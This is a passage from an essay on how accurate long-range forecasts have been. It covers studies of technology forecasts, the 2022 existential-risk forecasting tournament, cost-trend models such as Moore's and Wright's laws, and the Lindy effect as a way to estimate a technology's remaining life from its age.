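The last column averages the chance rate over all the horizons in each group, up to 36 years. By this measure, ten-year forecasts succeeded nearly three times as often as guesses, but forecasts beyond twenty years did only a little better than guesses, even though the success rates were similar.

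The size of forecasters' advantage over guessing at long horizons depends on the null model. Mullins's is questionable because it assumes that every predicted event happens within the 59 years, though many never do. If each event instead had a constant 3% chance of happening each year, a guess's success rate would rise only from 13% at ten years to 22% at 33. Forecasters would then keep more of their advantage at long horizons, though still less than at ten years.

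Muehlhauser distrusted both the 2013 study's null model and Mullins's, partly because Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast correctly described which antennas would make up the deep-space stations on Earth in 1985, but the scorers marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations had already looked like that in 1972. A 1978 forecast put the share of Canadian women in registered employment at 55.2% in 1990, fairly close to the true figure of 58.5%, but the scorers marked it wrong because the share had reached 55% in 1985.

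Other forecasts don't predict the date of an event. One said that the world would have fewer than seven billion people in 2000, and another that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy by then. Mullins reported that her data contained no negative forecasts, but the fusion forecast is one. Many forecasts of this kind were given an error of zero years, which made the forecasters look more accurate, while the forecasts about antennas and Canadian women made them look less accurate. Nobody has worked out the net effect, so neither the 35% figure nor its flatness across horizons is very reliable.

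Forecasts that state a probability for an event within a fixed period do not need a margin. Tetlock's experts made forecasts of this kind, and Muehlhauser looked up how their accuracy changed with distance. Their probabilities were off by about 15 percentage points on average for questions one or two years ahead, and about 16 for questions three to five years ahead. The share of the variation in outcomes that they could predict fell from about 16% to 13%. Muehlhauser had expected a larger decline, because Tetlock has described it as a decline "toward chance".

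The longer-range questions from the same project could all be scored by 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, covers 13 people who answered in 1988 and 34 who answered in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance of 40 border changes and secessions. Fifteen of the 47 people counted as experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group counted as experts on borders.

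The table gives their Brier scores, where lower is better. The baseline is a forecaster whose stated probability is always the actual frequency of such events over the period. Nobody in 1997 could have known those frequencies, so it is a demanding standard.

| Question and forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
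| Nuclear weapons: baseline | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: baseline | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Forecasts score worse at longer horizons, but so does the baseline, because more changes happen in 25 years than in five and changes are harder to predict than no change. Comparison with the baseline is therefore a better measure of skill than the raw score. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third smaller than the baseline's at five and ten years, but only about an eighth smaller at 25. On nuclear questions, the experts' error was still half the baseline's at 25 years. Expertise made no difference on borders, where error grew two and a half times as fast as on nuclear questions.

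Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of this evidence. They chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Forecasters could answer only in steps of 10%, so anyone who thought an event had a 3% chance had to answer zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. The researchers also fitted curves to the scores and extended them. If the curves hold, the border forecasters would stop beating someone who always answers 50% just after fifty years, while the nuclear experts would still be ahead at one hundred years. But the curves were fitted to only three horizons, and always answering 50% is easy to beat when most borders never move. At 25 years, answering that no border would change already did better, with a score of 0.23.

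Some of the best evidence on fifty-year forecasts comes from economic statistics. The economists Lunsford and West (2024) tested how well six statistical models predicted the spread of outcomes in long annual records of ten economic variables from several countries. Some of the models were reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years, but none was at 50. No comparably long, consistent record of software use exists.

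### Experts against trend methods

Mullins also compared forecasting methods. Of the 435 forecasts, 420 used the methods below, and the other 15 used rarer ones. The average error covers only events that eventually happened and excludes the most extreme errors.

| Method | Succeeded | Success rate | Average error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 of 80 | 48% | 5.4 |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 of 37 | 41% | 7.3 |
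| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% | 5.0 |
| Games and scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% | 6.7 |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% | 10.1 |

Trend analysis extends past data or developments into the future, and models are usually computer simulations of, for example, the world economy. The gap between quantitative trends and expert opinion looks decisive. Mullins tested it and found that such a gap would arise by chance about one time in ten thousand.

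But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single report, published in 1964 by the research organisation RAND. It was the oldest document in the sample and among the vaguest. It forecast that soldiers would have a lightweight, rocket-type weapon by 1984. The bazooka dated from 1942, so the scorers wondered whether they had misunderstood the forecast. About a quarter of the expert forecasts were for more than 35 years ahead, and all of those failed. The low score could therefore be due to the experts themselves, the year they were writing, the vague wording or the long time spans, and the data are not enough to separate these causes.

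The trend forecasts have the same problem. Half of the successful quantitative trend forecasts came from one NASA document, *Outlook for Space*, where 19 of 28 forecasts succeeded. In the other two documents, about the growth of cities and about farming, 19 of 50 succeeded, or 38%, the same rate as for the models. NASA was also forecasting technology that it would partly build itself, which is easier than forecasting what other people will do. Forecasts from one document share authors, a date and assumptions, so a test that treats them as independent makes the gap look more certain than it is.

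Mullins concluded that all the methods beat an uninformed guess, but in her own figures expert opinion succeeded less often (16%) than a guess (21%). She tested only whether each method did significantly worse than a guess, and counted every method that didn't as better.

Even the 21% chance rate is probably too low, because it is an average over horizons from 1 to 36 years, and no forecast in the study looked less than ten years ahead. Averaging from 10 to 36 years instead gives 25%. An appendix table counts 9 expert successes in 61 and gives a 0.04 probability of doing that badly by luck. That probability is correct for a chance rate of 25%, but for the 21% printed above the table it would be about 0.15. Whether the RAND experts did worse than guessing therefore depends on which chance rate is used.

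In Mullins's data, only about a third of the expert forecasts had come true at any date, against about two-thirds of the quantitative trend forecasts. This does not support the earlier conclusion of Fye et al. that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. Fye et al. had found that expert methods produced the largest number of forecasts that had come true at any date, while quantitative methods came closest to the right date.

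A fairer comparison gives both sides the same questions. Mullins cites a 1983 experiment by Carbone and colleagues in which experts reviewed and adjusted statistical forecasts and made them less accurate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger test, a tournament on threats to humanity. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts took part. Forecasting ended on 31 October 2022, and 38 of the 172 questions had come due by mid-2025.

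The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have placed them at about the third percentile of the participants. But the individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

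Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend. The institute points out that many questions were about rare events that did not happen or about slow-moving quantities, which suit simple rules. Because the horizons were under three years, the result is also little evidence about forecasts decades ahead. Still, the result is better evidence for trend methods than Mullins's table, because the questions were the same for everyone.

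### The 2022 forecasts about AI

Both groups did badly on the tournament's questions about AI. Three asked how well language models would score on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). A fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

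| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four forecasts underestimated progress. The errors were not independent, because all four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved. Forecasters had also underestimated progress in earlier contests. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters in 2021 expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely.

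The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who tracked forecasts of this kind from 2021 to 2023, found that the actual scores fell far into the upper tail of people's predictions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that a group of superforecasters were the furthest off. Steinhardt's own predictions and those on the public forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. Experts were also more accurate than superforecasters on AI in the 2022 tournament, although the two groups were equally accurate overall. Superforecasters tend to expect little change, which works on most questions but probably hurt their accuracy most where change was fastest.

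These misses seem to conflict with Albright's finding that computing forecasts have the best record, partly because the two sets of forecasts were scored differently. Kahn and Wiener predicted only whether an innovation would arrive by 2000, so one that came ten years early still counted as a success. Tournament forecasters gave probabilities that progress would reach particular levels by particular dates, so those who correctly expected computers to improve but underestimated how fast lost marks.

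Forecasts about climate technology in the same tournament erred in the opposite direction and were too optimistic. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the median forecasts were 0.32 million tonnes a year from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts, which were 32 and 60 times the actual figure of 0.01 million. Correcting every forecast for technological optimism would have improved the hydrogen forecasts and made the AI forecasts worse. Fye et al. and Mullins had also found that forecasts are about as likely to be too early as too late.

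The next group of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1%, and experts put it at 9%.

Accuracy over three years did not help identify whom to trust about the next seventy-five. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their views on the risks facing humanity by 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's mind. Tetlock's 1997 forecasters had also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat by 2097. The proliferation experts, who had been more accurate at 10 and 25 years, gave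 an average of 40%, and the others gave 42%.

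## Extrapolating cost and performance trends

The simplest way to forecast a technology is to assume that it will keep improving at its past rate. Quantitative trend forecasts had the highest success rate in Mullins's sample, at 48%, and the forecasters in the 2022 tournament did not beat a simple trend rule. Cost data allow a closer test of this method, because a price per watt leaves much less room for interpretation than a phrase like "wide access", and companies and governments have recorded prices for decades. Researchers have used those records to make thousands of forecasts of past prices, almost all for horizons of twenty years or less.

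### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former chief executive of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for the more general claim that a technology's cost falls by a steady percentage each year. The formula is *pₜ* = *p*₀e^(*μt*), where *p*₀ is the initial cost, *pₜ* is the cost *t* years later, and *μ* is the yearly change in the logarithm of the cost. If *μ* is −0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5% a year. Solar panel prices have fallen at roughly that rate since 1980.

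Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane manufacture. Under this law, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles. If the percentage is 20%, the 2,000th unit costs 80% as much as the 1,000th, and the 4,000th costs 64% as much. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

Under Moore's law, costs fall over time regardless of what anyone does, whereas under Wright's law they fall as cumulative production grows, so a government could make solar modules cheaper sooner by buying more of them.

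### The random-walk model

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned Moore's law into a forecast with error bars. They assumed that the logarithm of the cost follows a random walk with drift:

*yₜ* = *yₜ₋₁* + *μ* + *nₜ*

Here *yₜ* is the natural logarithm of the cost in year *t*, and *μ*, the drift, is the steady yearly change. The last term, *nₜ*, is that year's random shock, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *K*. Because the model uses logarithms, a shock of 0.15 makes the cost about 16% higher than the drift alone would.

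The older approach was to fit a straight line to the logarithms of past costs and treat every departure from it as temporary. In a random walk, a shock has a lasting effect, because next year's cost starts from wherever this year's ended. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) fitted straight lines. The price of solar electricity had recently risen above its line, so the paper's forecast for the following year dropped sharply from the last recorded price, whereas a random-walk forecast would have started from that price.

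To forecast *τ* years ahead, the forecaster takes the latest value of *y* and adds *τ* times the estimated drift. The estimate is the average yearly change over the past *m* years. Two sources of error then build up. The shocks of the next *τ* years accumulate, which adds *K*²*τ* to the variance of the error (its average squared size). The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, because past shocks distorted it. Its variance is *K*²/*m*, and the forecast multiplies the mistake by *τ*, which adds *K*²*τ*²/*m*. The total is:

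variance of the forecast error = *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The error is the actual value of *y* minus the forecast value, *K* is the size of a typical yearly shock, *τ* is the horizon in years, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The square root of the variance is the typical error in the logarithm, and raising e to that power gives the error as a multiple of the cost.

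Suppose that *K* is 0.15, which is about right for solar modules, and that the forecaster has 30 yearly changes to work from. At ten years, *τ* + *τ*²/*m* is 10 + 100/30, or 13.3. Multiplying its square root, 3.65, by 0.15 gives 0.55, and e^0.55 is about 1.7. A typical forecast is too high or too low by a factor of 1.7, and about a third of forecasts miss by more than that. At one hundred years the sum is 100 + 10,000/30, or 433, and the typical error is a factor of about 23. At one thousand years the typical error is a factor of more than a trillion, so the forecast is worthless.

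In the formula, three-quarters of the variance at ten years comes from future shocks, which no amount of data would reduce. At one hundred years, more than three-quarters comes from error in the estimated drift, so a longer record helps, but even with a century of data the typical error would be a factor of about 8.

### Thousands of forecasts of the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only what people could have known then. They collected cost records for 66 products and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. From every possible starting year, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast the cost in each later year, up to twenty years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts.

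The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attributed the difference to autocorrelation, meaning that years of unusually slow progress tend to follow one another. They let a fraction *θ* of each shock carry over into the next year. With *θ* set at 0.63, the predicted errors matched the observed ones at almost every horizon. In the example above, this raises the typical error from a factor of 1.7 to a factor of 2.1 at ten years, and from a factor of 23 to about 71 at one hundred years.

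Their published solar forecast can be used to check the arithmetic. It used a drift of −0.10, 33 yearly changes, the same *K* of 0.15 and the *θ* of 0.63, and gave roughly a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Over those 17 years, the expected fall in the logarithm of the price is 1.7, and the typical error from the formula with autocorrelation is 1.03. To show no fall, the price would have to end up 1.65 typical errors above the forecast, which has a 5% chance of happening. Without autocorrelation, the same calculation gives 1.3%.

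The test was easier than a real forecast because Farmer and Lafond used each product's whole record to decide whether it had become cheaper, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. One of the 13 products they dropped was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year in their data. The hindcasts therefore show how well the model predicts technologies that turned out to improve. Even for those, progress was slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond about eleven years, though there were fewer data for those horizons.

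The value of *θ* is also doubtful. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it made the predicted errors match the observed ones, but their average estimate from individual products was only about 0.25. The higher value may be making up for something the model leaves out, such as changes in the drift, and they could not establish that the model is correctly specified.

The sample is odd because Farmer and Lafond included whatever data they could find. Of the 53 products, 39 are chemicals, plastics or metals, four are electronic hardware and none is software. Longer records also produce more forecasts, so American milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for about a fifth of the 6,391 forecasts. Giving every product equal weight did not change the results much. Milk is also the only record long enough for a forecast of 73 years, the longest they tried, so the figures above for one hundred years rest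 on the formula alone. They suspected that Moore's law is a reasonable approximation only over about fifty years or less, because long records of computing show improvement that speeds up.

### Time or production

Nagy and colleagues compared how well six laws forecast the costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. A law that related cost to yearly output was less accurate at short horizons. Another, which combined Wright's law with Moore's, fit past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

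Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, used the random-walk approach to compare the two laws again on 51 products. Wright's law was only slightly better, even though Lafond and colleagues gave it a large advantage by supplying the true number of units manufacturers went on to make, which a forecaster would have to predict. The two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

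Wright's law and Moore's law are so alike because production usually grows at a steady rate. Costs that fall by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production then also fall by a fixed percentage each year. For solar modules, the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318 a year, and cost fell by 23% per doubling, which corresponds to an exponent of −0.38. Multiplying 0.318 by −0.38 gives −0.121, the same yearly change in the logarithm of cost that Lafond and colleagues measured directly. Even when yearly output fluctuates, cumulative production grows more smoothly, so the two laws are rarely distinguishable in the data.

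Forecasts based on time and forecasts based on cumulative production would diverge if somebody deliberately increased production, provided that production does lower costs. Lafond and colleagues considered the correlation well established but not the cause, since cheaper products also sell more. Their sodium data fit a curve but provide little evidence about learning. The cost fell by 1.3% a year while cumulative production grew by 1.2%, so the fitted curve implies a 56% fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative production. At that rate a doubling takes nearly sixty years, and the data cover only sixteen.

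Forecasting costs with Wright's law also requires forecasting production. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) puts battery packs for electric trucks at $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, down from about $100 in 2024. It combines a learning rate of 28% (the fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative production) with the 60% a year at which production has been growing. But at that growth rate, the four doublings needed to reach $27 would take only about six years. If the growth continued until 2050, the same curve would give a price of about 30 cents. The forecast can only be right if growth slows sharply, and the price in 2050 depends far more on when it slows than on the learning rate.

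Researchers often model such slowing with S-shaped adoption curves, but the uncertainty remains large. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, gives a 90% interval for solar generation in 2050 of 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year, a range of about five doublings. Even if Wright's law held exactly, with costs falling 23% per doubling, modules would cost about four times as much at the low end as at the high end.

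Cost forecasts also depend on what counts as experience. For electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen, a modeller has to decide whether one design gets cheaper when manufacturers build another, and whether plants in China bring down costs in Europe. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) reports that defensible choices can lead to materially different modelled costs, even with the same learning rate.

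### Experts against models

Forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades, according to Farmer and Lafond. They gave this as one reason to want an alternative to expert opinion, which is still the usual forecasting method.

In 2021 Jing Meng, Laura Diaz Anadon and two colleagues published *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, the first systematic comparison of the two methods. They took experts' probability forecasts for six energy technologies, and forecasts from four models based on Moore's and Wright's laws that started from the same period, and checked both against actual costs in 2019, at most ten years later. CMCC, an institute that took part, reports in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the models' ranges were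 much more likely to contain the actual cost. The models' middle estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies.

The models did better than the experts, but both overestimated costs in five of the six cases. Meng and colleagues thought the likely cause was change across the whole energy sector, driven by policy and by social and market forces. That is a reason for caution about the models' better results, because six related technologies over one favourable decade are close to a single test. In the paper's new forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges again tended to be narrower than the models'.

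Wind experts have been too sure of their cost forecasts. In 2015 Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, asked wind specialists for a cost so low that it had only a 10% chance of being reached. Actual costs by 2019–20 were lower still. Beiter, Wiser and colleagues found in *Expert Elicitation Survey Predicts 37% to 49% Declines in Wind Energy Costs* that by 2020 the specialists had halved their estimates for 2050. Extrapolating the long-term trend would also have overestimated costs. Berkeley Lab estimated that the cost of onshore wind fell by 35–46% per doubling of cumulative capacity from 2015 to 2020, two to four times the long-term rate.

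A collection of 1,100 expert forecasts pointed to a battery price of about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but manufacturers reached that price in 2024. Published projections of energy costs also tend to be too high. *Are we too pessimistic?* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues) reviewed 40 studies published since 2020, covering more than 150 scenarios for solar power, wind power and batteries. Most of the projected costs for 2050 were about the same as costs today. For large solar plants in the United States, the projected investment cost in 2050 was 30% higher than the current one.

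Some forecasts have been too optimistic. The Clean Air Task Force (2023), an environmental group, linked failed auctions and cancelled offshore wind projects in Britain and the United States to planners relying on a single forecast of falling costs. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament were far too hopeful about hydrogen. The evidence, most of it about energy, favours trend models over expert cost estimates for technologies that have long been getting cheaper.

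Models need data, so they cannot help with a technology that hardly anybody has built. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) recommends instead asking experts how complex a design is and how much it must be adapted to each site, which they judge well. Researchers can then look up how quickly similar technologies became cheaper. In a 2024 test of this approach on three energy technologies, Sievert and colleagues found the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%.

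### When a trend breaks

Coal-fired power stations had one of the longest cost trends in energy. The first public ones opened in 1882, and the cost of building them fell for much of the twentieth century, then began to rise around 1980. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney and colleagues, 2010) documents the reversal. A forecaster who extended the trend in 1975 would have had half a century of evidence and still been wrong about its direction within a few years. Anyone who extends such a trend assumes that people will keep wanting the same kind of power station. Farmer and Lafond note that making electricity cleaner and safer costs money, which has affected the price of power from coal.

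Some of the limits on coal were easier to foresee. Its inflation-adjusted price has shown no long-term trend in 150 years, and fuel now makes up about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity. Typical plants turn about a third of the coal's energy into electricity. Doubling that share would be a remarkable achievement but would only halve the fuel cost, whereas the price of solar modules halves about every seven and a half years.

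It is hard to recognise a break in a trend while it is happening. Solar prices also rose above their trend in the 2000s. Industry experts cited by Nagy and colleagues expected the rise to be short-lived, and they were right. The price of a module had fallen to $0.82 per watt by 2013. Someone in the early 1980s who had seen a few years of rising prices for coal plants could have made the same prediction and been wrong.

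Trends can also speed up. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) reports that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit has followed Wright's law closely since the start of the space age, but that a statistical test shows faster progress since 2010. Its main forecast is that the cost will fall from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040. This assumes that the mass launched into orbit will keep growing by 13.3% a year, the average since 2010, so the forecast depends on the faster phase lasting.

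Farmer and Lafond did not model breaks in the trends, but their data contain several, so the errors they measured include their effects. Their error bars are wide enough to allow for breaks of the usual size and frequency in those 53 products, but do not show when the next break will occur.

### What a cost trend leaves out

A cost trend tracks the cost of performing a function, usually one that hardware performs. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of hard disk storage fell by about 44% a year. Someone who knew this in 1990 could have predicted that companies would be able to afford to keep far more records. But the trend would not have helped them predict that companies would keep those records in SQL databases, or that programmers in 2025 would prefer PostgreSQL to DB2, because storage would have become just as cheap if every company had chosen a different standard.

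A trend also gives little idea of what people will do with the cheaper capability. Kurzweil's projection of exponential growth in computing power was roughly right about what $1,000 would buy in 2009, but he also expected people to be using computers the size of rings and pins by then, and they were not.

Knowing about products doesn't seem to help predict capabilities either. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) describes a model that used four measures of a capability's own history to predict whether it would advance in a given year. Adding twenty indicators about the products on the market made the predictions less accurate in most years from 2005 to 2023, and made the model overconfident about the advances it rated most likely.

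Software has no obvious trend to extrapolate. Python and PostgreSQL are free, so their price cannot fall, and copying a program costs almost nothing. One possible exception is AI, where researchers can track both performance and cost. INET Oxford, the economics institute where Lafond works, has a programme to extend this kind of forecasting to the spread and performance of AI. Performance is harder to measure than cost because a test score cannot rise above 100%. Once the best systems get nearly everything right, researchers have to choose a harder test, and the trend starts again on a new scale.

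## Estimating remaining life from present age

Software has few cost trends to extrapolate, but forecasters nearly always know how old a program or language is. If programming languages show the Lindy effect, meaning that the longer a language has existed, the longer it can be expected to last, then Fortran, which IBM released in 1957, should outlast most languages released last year. Forecasters can also use age to estimate survival over any period, so it is tempting to use it for forecasts of a hundred or a thousand years, even though there is no track record to check them against.

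### From Lindy's to *Antifragile*

Lindy's was a New York delicatessen where comedians gathered at night to discuss who was doing well in show business. Albert Goldman described their theories in "Lindy's Law", a 1964 article in *The New Republic*. The comedians believed nearly the opposite of the modern law. They thought a comedian had a fixed stock of material, so one who appeared on television every week would soon use it up, while one who did only occasional specials might last for decades.

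The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot adopted the name in *The Fractal Geometry of Nature* (1982). He wrote that a person will, on average, go on to produce as much work as they have produced so far. In *The Lindy Effect* (2023), the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that the comedians had this principle in mind.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, extended the idea in *Antifragile* (2012) to "nonperishable" things, whose lifespans have no natural upper limit. He expects a book that has been in print for forty years to stay in print for another forty. If it survives ten more years, he then expects another fifty. Taleb also wrote that each year of survival doubles the remaining life expectancy, but this contradicts his own example, in which ten years of survival add only ten years to the remaining life expectancy.

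### Survival functions and hazard rates

Whether age helps a forecaster depends on how the risk of ending changes over time. The survival function, *S*(*t*), is the probability that a thing is still in use *t* years after it began. The hazard rate, *λ*(*t*), is the chance that it ends in the next short period, given that it has lasted until now, expressed as a rate per year. Either one determines the other:

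*S*(*t*) = e^(−*H*(*t*))

Here *H*(*t*) is the total hazard a thing has faced up to age *t*. If tools face a hazard of 0.02 a year, *H*(30) is 0.6. Since e^(−0.6) is about 0.55, about 55% of them would survive thirty years.

If the hazard is 0.03 a year at every age, a new tool has a 74% chance of lasting ten years, and a tool that is already fifty years old has the same chance of lasting another ten. Radioactive atoms decay in this way. Statisticians call this kind of process memoryless, and it produces no Lindy effect.

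Now suppose that the hazard at age *t* is 1/*t*, so that it falls from 0.1 a year at age ten to 0.02 at age fifty. Integrating the hazard between two ages gives the logarithm of their ratio, so the chance of surviving from the younger age to the older is the younger divided by the older. A ten-year-old tool has a 50% chance (10/20) of lasting ten more years, and a fifty-year-old tool has an 83% chance (50/60). This increase in expected remaining life with age is called the Lindy effect. If the hazard rises with age, as it does for adult humans, prospects worsen with age.

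### Mean and median

"About as long again" can mean two things. Mandelbrot and Taleb were describing the mean, or average, remaining life. Other writers use the median, the time by which half of the surviving cases will have ended. Eliazar (2017), in *Lindy’s Law*, studied the mathematics of things that "anti-age", as he puts it. According to Ord, he showed that if the mean remaining life is always the same multiple of the present age, lifespans must follow a Pareto distribution:

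*S*(*t*) = (*t*₀/*t*)^*α*

Here *t*₀ is the shortest possible lifespan, and *α* sets how quickly survival falls. The hazard at age *t* is *α*/*t*. If the mean remaining life equals the age, *α* is 2, and if the median remaining life equals the age, *α* is 1. For a book that has been in print for forty years, the median remaining life is about 17 years if *α* is 2 and 40 years if *α* is 1.

| | Mean equals age (*α* = 2) | Median equals age (*α* = 1) |
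|---|---|---|
| Chance of 40 more years | 25% | 50% |
| Chance of 100 more years | 8% | 29% |
| Chance of 1,000 more years | 0.15% | 3.8% |
| Median remaining life | 17 years | 40 years |
| Mean remaining life | 40 years | infinite |

In Taleb's version, a typical forty-year-old book lasts 17 more years, but a few very long-lived books raise the average to forty more. When *α* is 1, the rare survivors last so long that the average is infinite. Ord points out that the two versions cannot both be true of the same things, so anyone who believes in an exact Lindy effect has to choose between them.

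Balbi and Grimaldi (2024), in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*, applied the effect to signals from alien technology, with lifespans between one year and a billion years. In the mean version, a detected signal would have a 95% chance of lasting less than 20 years in total. In the median version, their formula gives a limit of about 350 million years. Nobody has data on alien transmitters, so the whole difference comes from the choice of *α*.

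### Survival as evidence of a low hazard

Taleb took a long past as a sign of robustness. He was especially interested in things he called antifragile, which grow stronger under shocks. Ord showed that a constant hazard is enough to produce the Lindy effect if the forecaster doesn't know how high the hazard is. The effect doesn't require things to grow stronger or their hazard to fall.

He starts with a problem that Pierre-Simon Laplace studied two centuries ago. An urn holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion, and every proportion is equally likely. Somebody draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. After *n* white balls in a row, the chance that the next is black is 1/(*n* + 2), which is 1 in 12 after ten draws and 1 in 102 after a hundred. The chance falls because a long run of white balls is evidence that the urn holds few black ones.

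The same reasoning works for lifespans. Let the hazard be a constant *k*, equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum *K*. The chance of surviving to age *t* is then the average of e^(−*kt*) over all the possible values of *k*:

*S*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*Kt*)) / (*Kt*)

Once *Kt* is large, the share of cases that reach age *t* is almost exactly 1/(*Kt*), which is the Pareto form with *α* = 1. For example, if *K* is 0.5 a year, 10% of cases reach age 20 and 5% reach age 40, so half of those that reach 20 last at least another 20 years. The median remaining life equals the current age, even though each case has a constant hazard.

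The average hazard of a group of tools can fall with age even if each tool's own hazard stays the same. Suppose that, of 100 new tools, 50 are fragile, with a 30% chance of falling out of use each year, and 50 are sturdy, with a 3% chance. The average chance is 16.5% at the start. After ten years, one or two fragile tools and about 37 sturdy ones remain, and the average has dropped to 4% because most of the fragile tools are gone, an effect Ord calls winnowing.

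Winnowing and real strengthening can produce identical lifespans. According to Ord, a researcher could tell them apart only by inspecting the individual cases closely or running repeated trials on one of them. If winnowing explains the effect, a tool's long life is good evidence of durability only when the tool had a real chance of failing. In that case, forty years of use is weaker evidence for a language that one large employer required than for one that programmers kept choosing. Some technologies may also gain strength with age, for instance as more systems come to depend on them.

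Ord extended the result to hazards that rise. If the hazard grows as a power of age, such as age squared, and the forecaster doesn't know the scale of the hazard, older cases still have longer expected futures. A program that becomes harder to maintain every year can show the Lindy effect, because its long survival suggests it started out unusually sturdy. The effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, as it does late in human life.

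Taleb later suggested another mechanism, in which a thing's health wanders up and down at random and it ends when its health falls to a minimum level. This gives *α* = 1/2, so the median remaining life is three times the age.

The effect fades if every case faces some minimum hazard above zero, however small. In the group of 100 tools, the average chance of ending within a year is 3.04% after twenty years and can never fall below 3%, so a tool can expect about 33 more years whether it is twenty or two hundred years old. A minimum hazard matters most at long horizons. Even a minimum of 1% a year would leave a chance of at most about 4 in 100,000 of lasting a thousand years.

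### Which things show the effect

Ord distinguishes an effect in observed lifespans from one in what a sensible person would expect. Experiments can disprove only the first. Among living things, he finds it in species that produce many offspring and lose most of them early, including many insects, rodents, frogs and grasses. It holds over much of their lives, though ageing may eventually outweigh it. Humans past infancy don't show it. Ord also mentions buildings as an example, but only in passing.

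Frogs and grasses are perishable, so these cases undermine Taleb's rule that the Lindy effect applies only to nonperishable things. Taleb also held that the effect applies at every level of grouping, for example to each type of car as well as to cars in general. Ord gives radioactivity as a counterexample. A mixture of isotopes shows the effect because the fast-decaying ones vanish first, but atoms of a single isotope do not. Similarly, all software taken together might show a strong Lindy effect while the tools within one narrow category show none.

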